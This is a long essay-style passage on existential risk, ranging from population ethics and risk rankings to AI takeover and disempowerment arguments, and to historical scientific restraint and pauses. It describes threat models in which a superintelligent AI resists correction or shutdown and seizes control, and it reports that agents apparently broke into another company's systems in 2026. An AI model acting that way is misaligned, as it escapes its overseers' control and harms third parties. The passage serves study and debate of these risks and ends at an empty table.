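The premise about extinction is the least obvious. In a 2019 study, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked the public a version of Parfit's question in which a disaster killed either 80 or 100 per cent of people. Fewer than a quarter of one group agreed with Parfit about which difference was larger. When the disaster sterilised people instead of killing them, as in Schell's example, nearly half did. This suggests that the thought of so many deaths distracts people from the future, as Schell had expected, but it doesn't show which answer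 is right.

The main philosophical objection is that people who are never born don't miss anything. Parfit knew it was hard to answer. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy that causes a disaster centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom, so the victims would never have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them. Parfit still thought the policy was wrong, but he could not find a principle that explained why without leading to other conclusions he rejected. One of these was that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. He called the missing principle "Theory X", and wrote that people deciding about nuclear energy should, if possible, not learn that he had failed to find it. Matthew Rendall has since claimed to lay the foundation for such a theory.

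Another objection is that Sagan's number is too high, even if future people matter. If each year's births count for 1 per cent less than those of the year before, all future births count as about 5 billion, not 500 trillion. Most philosophers reject this discounting, because suffering is no less real when it happens later. They find it harder to answer an argument from the philosopher David Thorstad. If humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out every year from other causes, it will last another 1,000 years on average, and only about 50 billion more people will be born. Preventing one disaster is then worth a ten-thousandth of what Sagan calculated. So the more likely people think extinction is, the less value they should see in preventing a single cause of it, unless they also think the danger will soon pass.

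Supporters can avoid all of this by counting only people now alive. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 quadrillion, and lowering the chance by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $340 billion. Rendall notes that the judge Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at only $600 trillion in 2004, an estimate Posner called very conservative. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on such risks. This is a strong practical argument, but it gives up the original premise, because it treats a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people as 99 per cent as bad as extinction.

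### Which technologies belong?

Neither nuclear war nor an engineered pathogen would easily kill everyone. The biologists Sagan quoted thought nuclear war might eventually leave no survivors in the Northern Hemisphere, but they said only that the extinction of the whole species "cannot be excluded". The two superpowers have since dismantled most of their warheads, and the climate effects of using the rest are still disputed. An engineered pathogen might reach places that nuclear war would spare, but its designers would have to make it deadly and infectious yet slow to be noticed.

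Bostrom's definition partly avoids this difficulty, because a civilisation that collapses and never recovers also counts as an existential disaster. But the definition includes "crunches", in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. It could class a million years of peace and comfort as a catastrophe if people chose to remain human, while many people would call that a success. Anyone who uses the category therefore has to say what humanity's potential is, and people disagree about that far more than about extinction.

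No past disaster or accepted theory supports the fear of AI, yet the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* printed Yudkowsky's chapter on it in the same format as those on nuclear war and climate change. A critic could say that this association made the idea respectable, which may explain why people took it seriously but does not refute it. The argument that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves has to be judged separately, and critics have found flaws in its details more easily than in its outline.

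AI also differs from the other dangers in that it might reduce them. Yudkowsky described it in his title as both a "positive and negative factor in global risk". A superintelligent AI might stop a pandemic, for example, so delaying it could do harm. But in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that from a utilitarian point of view, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. On his premises, safety should come far ahead of speed. AI companies that cite the benefits of superintelligence as a reason to hurry need a different argument, such as that a medical breakthrough could save people now.

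The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a historian of extinction, object to the ideas behind the whole project. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they traced the pursuit of AGI to related movements including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. They argued that these movements inherited ideas from eugenics and promise a utopia for the few, and that their followers use fear of extinction to draw attention away from people AI already harms. Instead of AGI, they proposed building AI systems that have limited, well-defined tasks and that engineers can test.

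Many of the historical links are real. Bostrom co-founded an international transhumanist association in 1998, and Yudkowsky took part in transhumanist mailing lists. Both hoped for superintelligence before they became known for warning about it. This history helps explain why some of the people who most fear AGI have also helped to build it, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Many people worry about AI without sharing these movements' beliefs, and Norbert Wiener did so long before the movements existed. People can support the proposal about limited systems without settling the dispute, because fear of losing control of AGI is also a good reason to support it.

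### Ranking the causes

Comparing causes requires estimates, and these estimates have changed a great deal. At an Oxford conference in 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute asked participants to estimate how likely various causes were to end humanity by 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord published his own estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century.

| Cause | Median at the conference, 2008 | Ord, 2020 |
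|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with nanotechnology | 5% | No separate estimate |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | About 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | No estimate | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% |

Nanotechnology ranked first on Bostrom's list in 2002 and tied for first in 2008, but by 2020 it no longer had its own entry. Specialists may have learned something in that time, since the molecular machines Drexler described have not appeared. But if a top-ranked risk can lose its entry within 12 years, a low rank is a poor reason to neglect a risk.

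Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, criticised the field's methods in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" had dominated the field, built on transhumanism, longtermism and the utilitarian aim of maximising total happiness. Few people hold those views, yet those views had shaped the definition of a risk that everyone was supposed to face. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from any particular vision of the future, and to give a wider public a say in which risks are acceptable.

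They also objected to examining dangers one at a time. Researchers who study ordinary disasters look at the hazard, the people exposed to it and how vulnerable they are. An earthquake kills far more people where buildings are weak, and a drought might likewise do little harm in one decade and cause a war in another. A table with one row for each cause cannot show such combinations and tends to favour dangers that could kill everyone by themselves.

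Some researchers in the field have accepted part of this criticism. Beard and Bronson say researchers now also draw on disaster studies and treat the world as a connected system. They admit that nobody can say exactly how large these risks are, and that public demand for precise answers has encouraged claims that later proved wrong. Defenders of ranking can reply that money and attention are limited, so people will rank the dangers anyway, and it's better to do so openly. They are right, but their argument also supports Cremer and Kemp's case for involving a wider public. Experts may know best how likely a pandemic is, but they have no special authority to decide how much a comfortable world without posthumans is worth.

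In *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods objected to the category on moral grounds, because a definition that requires global harm leaves out genocides, including the colonial killing of indigenous peoples, for whom the catastrophe was total. Bostrom's 2002 paper invited this criticism when it described even the worst disasters of history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Researchers can study extinction without thinking smaller disasters unimportant. But anyone who accepts Sagan's multiplication has to explain why a small chance of extinction would not nearly always take priority over those disasters.

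### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the time it appeared. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited researchers in AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. People from the older fields signed too, including Robock, whose models had revived the theory of nuclear winter, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

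The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement claims less than many headlines suggested. It gives no probability, and "alongside" does not mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. It mentions extinction only for AI and calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks". That term is looser than "existential risk", so someone could sign without believing that either could end humanity. The statement also proposes no action, so a company could sign it and keep building AI.

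The organisers wanted the statement to be short. They explained in its introduction that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement would show how many experts shared that concern. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that a long list of possible measures would have diluted the message. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private. He answered critics who thought it ignored bias and misinformation by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. He also compared the signatories to the atomic scientists who had warned about their own invention, and quoted Oppenheimer.

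None of these remarks explains why the sentence leaves out climate change. "Such as" introduces examples, so the omission doesn't rule climate change out of the list. Climate change may have been left out because it seemed less likely to cause extinction, though Ord's estimates were the same for climate change and nuclear war. Another possible reason is that pandemics and nuclear war are sudden emergencies, closer to the AI disaster that many signatories feared. Climate policy also divides American politicians sharply along party lines, so mentioning climate change might have lost the statement signatures or sympathy. This last explanation seems the most likely because the statement was meant to unite as many people as possible, but it is a guess.

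In December 2022 the US Congress had passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered an assessment of a longer list of dangers, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe changes to the climate, and emerging technologies. RAND, by then led by Matheny, published the assessment in 2024 and examined AI as the emerging technology.

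## Sudden catastrophe and slow accumulation

The 2023 statement on extinction compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, both of which can kill millions of people quickly. Climate change, which the statement left out, builds up slowly. No single tonne of carbon dioxide matters much, and nobody can name the day the damage began. Writers on AI have used both patterns. Some expect a machine to take control in one decisive event, while others expect many smaller harms to accumulate until the institutions people depend on stop working.

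### Tipping points

A slow cause can have an abrupt effect. In 2008 the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and his colleagues defined a tipping point as a threshold at which a tiny disturbance can change the state or development of a system. They listed large parts of the Earth that might have one, including the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north.

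Such thresholds come from feedback, which can either resist a change (balancing feedback) or add to it (reinforcing feedback). The top of the Greenland ice sheet is about three kilometres high, where the air is cold. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Once the surface has sunk far enough, the ice would go on shrinking even if the climate stopped warming. Much of it would grow back only if the climate became colder than it was when the melting began.

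Acceleration without a tipping point is easier to stop. If a country's emissions grow by 3 per cent a year, each year's increase is larger than the last, but the growth ends when people stop burning more fuel each year. Past a tipping point, removing the original cause is no longer enough to stop the change, which can be fast or slow. Coral reefs can die within a decade. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay, Lenton and others put Greenland's threshold at about 1.5 °C of global warming, with a range from 0.8 to 3 °C, but estimated that the ice would take at least 1,000 years to disappear.

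The *Global Tipping Points Report* of October 2025, which Lenton led, concluded that warm-water reefs were already passing their tipping point. It put the threshold at about 1.2 °C of warming, and the world had warmed by about 1.4 °C. Some reef scientists thought this conclusion was too definite, because reefs differ and some corals may adapt. The thresholds of most other systems are even less certain.

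Systemic risk is the danger that a failure in one part of a system will spread until the whole system fails. Meltwater from Greenland could weaken the Atlantic currents, for example, and weaker currents could shift the rain the Amazon needs. In 2018 Will Steffen and colleagues hypothesized that a chain of such changes might begin at around 2 °C of warming and carry the Earth into a much hotter state.

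### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied these ideas to AI. She wanted to connect researchers worried about superintelligence with those worried about harms such as surveillance and disinformation, two groups that rarely worked together.

She defines a decisive risk as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make paperclips. It might kill people to prevent them from switching it off, or use their bodies as raw material. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some further event causes a permanent collapse.

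| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, none of them an existential threat alone |
| How the harm spreads | Through almost every part of society at once | Through particular sectors, whose problems then aggravate each other |
| Kasirzadeh's remedy | Central control, similar to nuclear non-proliferation | A network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find |

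Kasirzadeh draws on climate research, citing Lenton's 2008 paper on critical thresholds and Steffen's on tipping points. She also cites the book in which Jay Forrester modelled the whole world before *The Limits to Growth* did. She compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases and of nuclear weapons. The comparison with greenhouse gases fits better, because they do harm by accumulating. A warhead does no harm until somebody fires it, and a few more warheads hidden in submarines may even discourage an attack.

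Her argument depends on resilience, the ability to recover from damage. Suppose a country can repair 10 serious failures a year, such as blackouts and bank collapses. If it suffers 11 a year, the backlog grows by one each year. This accumulation has no tipping point, and a couple of quieter years would clear a small backlog.

Now suppose that every ten unrepaired failures reduce the number the country can repair each year by one, because engineers lack power and firms lack credit. At 11 failures a year, the backlog passes ten in the eighth year. The country can then repair fewer than nine failures a year. Even if new failures fell to nine a year, which the country once handled easily, the backlog would keep growing.

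### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a fictional collapse in 2040. It unfolds roughly as follows:

1. Personalised propaganda and convincing fakes fill public debate until rational discussion becomes nearly impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of such devices become able to attack power grids.
3. Democracies and dictatorships both expand surveillance. People censor themselves and lose trust in institutions.
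4. Automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and too few new ones appear. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the economy splits into American and Chinese blocs.
5. A cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets crash, and riots break out.
6. Errors in AI systems that used to be minor become serious and disrupt hospitals and communications.
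7. Governments are too busy with crises at home to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The first four steps would be terrible, but people could reverse them. Governments can tax wealth, secure devices and repeal surveillance laws, and engineers can restart a power grid. The scenario becomes an existential catastrophe only in the last step, and only if the survivors can't rebuild.

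That step also has the least argument behind it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains well how a collapse might spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. If the wars in the last step were nuclear, the slow process would end in a familiar kind of sudden catastrophe.

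A more modest claim avoids this problem. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI could make other catastrophes more likely without causing one itself. For example, rivalry over AI might raise the chance of war between great powers and make it harder for them to cooperate on anything else. If, to use illustrative figures, that rivalry raised the annual chance of nuclear war from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the chance over 50 years would rise from 22 to 39 per cent. The argument doesn't require superintelligence or a collapse that AI makes permanent.

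### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of society without it collapsing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

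If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, these reasons for looking after people would weaken. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to competitors that didn't. Workers would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and automated police would not refuse its orders. People in general could lose influence in these ways even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

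Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to support everyone else would move the problem elsewhere, since people would come to depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Their evidence is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and can ignore its citizens. But Norway is still a democracy after decades of large oil revenues. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that what governments do before the income from AI arrives matters a great deal.

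*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part to a short chain in which capable AI becomes widely used, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford to survive. The last link needs more explanation, because people can also live on investments or public support. Kulveit and colleagues address this by distinguishing two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say in how it develops. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

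Early signs might be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

Whether relative disempowerment is existential depends on the definition. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets worse. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to use "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which would exclude a comfortable but powerless humanity. If the broader definition is right, the important tipping point is when people could no longer regain control even if they wanted to. They might pass it without noticing, while living standards were still improving.

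Kulveit and colleagues leave open where such tipping points lie. They cite no climate research, so their argument here only resembles it, although they do cite Kasirzadeh, who used it. "Gradual" describes how control is lost, not necessarily how long the loss takes. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He thought that if this happened, it would most likely begin in the 2030s, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

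### Resistance

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues say much about resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects workers and voters to resist, as the Luddites did by breaking textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did by striking in 2023 and demanding rules on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which would make a "global and permanent" loss of control less likely.

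The complaint is slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh asks when balancing feedback would become too weak to contain a crisis, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but think AI could help governments suppress it. The Luddites are also an awkward example, because the machines they opposed stayed in use. But Jedlička is right that a forecast of society's behavior has to include people's reactions to the forecast. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise set off a sudden political conflict long before any machine could take over.

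### Nuclear war or nuclear winter?

In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack responded to the 2023 statement by arguing that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They wrote that comparing AI to the immediate effects of nuclear weapons encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. They thought AI was already causing widespread disruption through disinformation, political polarisation and fake media, and that its effects would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways, like the effects of smoke in the atmosphere.

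Nuclear winter is a good comparison for harm that reaches people far from its source, but not for harm with no clear beginning, because it starts with a war that particular leaders decide to fight. Disinformation has no such starting point, so it is closer to ordinary climate change. Both comparisons are analogies made later.

Nuclear war no longer fits the all-or-nothing description very well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that a limited war might not cause an irreversible nuclear winter but could still escalate.

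### Why a superhuman system might matter most

People who put the decisive case first usually begin with the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what to do, which Wiener described in 1960. Swoboda and colleagues set out the rest of the reasoning. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents others from changing that goal. Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence". A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and would probably succeed if it were far more intelligent than people.

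This argument also counts against the idea of gradual disempowerment. An AI able to replace people in every company, ministry and army could probably also seize control of them, without waiting for decades of economic change. On this view, people should first make sure such systems follow instructions, because a society that fails at this will not last long enough to suffer the slower problem.

Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this and still say that making machines obedient would not solve the problem they describe. The two dangers may also combine, since a society that had already given AI control of its power grids and police would be much easier for a hostile system to take over.

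Much of the disagreement is about warnings. If dangerous systems fail in small ways first, people can learn from the failures, as they have with aircraft. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a researcher who expects this, and replies that nobody knows how quickly AI will improve or how it will fail. It compares waiting for clear evidence to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is on fire. This argument is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that a sudden takeover is more likely than a slow decline. Small failures also help only if people fix the underlying cause, and officials often didn't do that after the false nuclear alarms.

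### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that superintelligence will arrive as a separate kind of actor, and compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world profoundly. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as organisations can change, however quickly laboratory research advances. That would leave time for laws, insurance and working habits to adapt.

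They also distinguish capability from power. A highly capable system can do little until people connect it to bank accounts, machinery or weapons, which they can refuse to do. They therefore recommend resilience, which includes better defences against cyberattacks, reporting of accidents and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because people would then all depend on the same few systems and one flaw could affect everyone.

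Resilience works well against accumulative risk. In the example of the country with a backlog of repairs, it means being able to repair things faster than they fail. It works much less well against a decisive event, which might leave nobody to make repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor think such an event is too speculative to justify restrictions that would make society more fragile in other ways.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on AI spreading slowly, and the evidence on this is mixed. Spending on coding agents at OpenAI rose rapidly during 2026, which shows that one organisation can adopt AI within months. However, a software company that builds AI is about the easiest place to do so, and a hospital or a court would face many more obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about competition. Caution may be profitable if companies that keep people in charge have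 fewer accidents and pay less for insurance, but if those companies only work more slowly, they will lose out to competitors.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics think the debate about catastrophe is harmful. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an AI doomsday encourages countries to race and lets a small group of technology executives dominate discussion of regulation. Timnit Gebru made a similar complaint about people who warn of extinction while investing heavily in AI. The best version of this argument is that time and money are limited. A parliament can pass only so many laws, and a company may prefer debating rules for imaginary future systems to paying for the harm its current products do through bias, fraud or invasion of privacy.

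Swoboda and colleagues tested the argument one premise at a time. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, while warnings about extinction were spreading. But they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They add that many academics and other people without a stake in AI companies signed the 2023 statement. Their point about cause and effect is sound, though they are not entirely neutral, because one of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

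Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public opinion in three online experiments, published in 2025, with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. In every experiment, people were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

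This is good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make the public forget about bias or disinformation. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and research funders, who, unlike survey participants, have to divide a limited budget. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage.

Climate scientists have a similar dispute. In 2024 Robert Kopp and colleagues argued that talk of tipping points confuses people and can distract them from cutting emissions, since warming does most of its damage without crossing a dramatic threshold. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could test whether the public reacts that way, but testing whether governments do would require tracking their spending and legislation.

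## Scientific restraint and international control

People who fear a technology usually want scientists or governments to restrain it, whether they expect a sudden disaster or a slow one. Scientists can withhold a result or postpone an experiment, and governments can agree to limit what anyone builds. Atomic scientists tried secrecy before the bomb existed and campaigned for international control afterward. People who worry about AI have since tried versions of both approaches, often with the older cases in mind.

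### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each split released. Szilard feared that this number would help Germany build a bomb, so he asked physicists in America, Britain and France not to publish it.

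Fermi disliked the idea but went along with it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its first results in March 1939. Szilard and Fermi then published theirs. In April the Paris group reported about 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals agreed to hold back papers on fission. Fermi's finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons stayed secret. A German measurement on impure graphite showed higher absorption, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

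In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb was made. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The report's first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the reactors that made plutonium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had the reference removed from the second edition. Soviet officials compared the two editions and found what he had cut.

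In the summer of 1939, Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support research on chain reactions. He wanted to keep the results from Germany, not to stop the bomb, and he changed his aim only when Germany was beaten.

By 1945 the government already had the knowledge that scientists could have withheld in 1939, and Szilard had little say in how it was used. In June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi answered that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July seventy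 scientists signed a petition written by Szilard, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombing.

### The Clock in 2026

Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote much of the Franck Report, later co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its founders had no official power left, so they turned to publicity, and the Doomsday Clock became their best-known device. A board of experts sets the clock by judgement, without a formula. In January 2026 the board moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

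In its statement, the board treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. It mentioned that armed forces use AI, that AI might be used to design biological threats, and that AI can spread false information. The board asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command.

The *Bulletin* has no single view on whether AI could end humanity. When Columbia Journalism Review questioned its editor, John Mecklin, about an article that mentioned fears that this debate distracts from present harms, he replied that contributors had always disagreed. He pointed to another article, co-written by the *Bulletin*'s chief executive, which called AI the nuclear bomb of the century. The Clock combines all such judgements into one number, which does not show how many of the 85 seconds are due to AI.

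### Asilomar and the pause on dangerous viruses

Biologists had more success than the physicists, at least for a while. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could restart.

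They matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The riskier ones needed sealed laboratories, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, or both, and a few remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, turned these rules into formal guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

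Several things made this restraint easier than Szilard's. The pause was short, and everyone knew what would end it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on public money, so a funder could enforce the rules. Hardly any industry existed yet, and no enemy government was known to be racing. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and most ethical questions.

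The gain-of-function pause of 2014 was harder to agree on. Three years earlier, two groups had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers voluntarily stopped for about a year, but many of their colleagues still thought the work too risky. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt. These measures mainly bind researchers who want US government funding. Berg could list the experiments he wanted stopped, but virologists still disagree about which ones count as gain-of-function research.

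### The AI versions

In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published two early studies by Katja Grace, one on Szilard and one on Asilomar, as possible examples of people acting on a new risk ahead of time. The studies are clear evidence that these cases influenced thinking about AI risk. Neither case closely resembles preparing for a risk decades away, because Szilard expected a war soon and the biologists had their experiments ready to run.

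In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for that research. Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar, where participants voted on a list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of them supported. One principle asked developers to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. Unlike in 1975, nobody stopped an experiment and no funder turned the principles into rules.

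OpenAI came closer to Szilard's method in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By August, two graduate students had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. The feared harm was too modest, and the delay too short, to show whether holding back helped. But the students' copy showed, as events in Paris had in 1939, that one group can keep its work secret only until another capable group publishes.

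In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited the Asilomar principles and listed gain-of-function research among the technologies on which society had already "hit pause". More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading company announced a pause. No body equivalent to the NIH backed the letter, and the six-month period was arbitrary, with no experiment or agreement that would clearly mark its end.

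AI companies did pause training in 2026, but for a different reason. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in late September after further incidents, and said it would resume when it was confident of additional safeguards.

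The companies lost time and money by pausing, so the pauses were more than gestures. But each company stopped because its own systems had misbehaved, and each decided for itself when to resume. This was more like closing a laboratory after an accident than like the 1974 moratorium, in which scientists and their competitors all stopped before anything had gone wrong. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its speed. So far the companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, which is useful but doesn't by itself slow anyone down.

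### Reading *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*

The Information's *Visiting Anthropic’s Favorite Atomic Author* reports that Amodei counts Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) among his favourite books and identifies with Szilard. Anthropic's employee book club ordered 100 copies and invited Rhodes to speak. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, a forum post by someone who works on AI governance, describes a lot of recent interest in the book in AI circles and recommends its sequel even more strongly for its treatment of policy.

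This is good evidence that nuclear history has shaped how some AI developers see themselves, but much weaker evidence about what they do, because Szilard's life supports opposite conclusions. A reader could learn from his experience in 1939 that responsible people should build a dangerous technology before their enemies do, or from 1945 that whoever builds it soon loses control over its use. Amodei, who runs a company that builds AI, puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25 per cent.

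Rhodes was not convinced by the comparison. He told The Information that new technologies always set off a moral panic, as coal and cars did, and that people gradually make them manageable through laws and customs. That describes cars fairly well, but it depends on early mistakes leaving enough people alive and in charge to write the laws, which people who fear a loss of control doubt.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

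Before Hiroshima, some atomic scientists had concluded that restraint by individuals would not be enough. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate its control. American officials took up versions of the idea in 1945.

The most detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by consultants led by Oppenheimer and named after the two officials responsible for it. The group thought inspections alone could not work, because if countries could own uranium mines and reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to judge each country's intentions. It proposed that only an international authority could own them, so that any other mine or plant would itself be a violation. The authority would spread its facilities among several countries so that no country would gain a large advantage by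 seizing those on its own soil. The plan also relied on "denaturing" uranium so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which later turned out to be technically impossible.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch changed the consultants' version, then presented his plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a different plan. Williams (2005) calls Baruch's plan revolutionary, though it failed.

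| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
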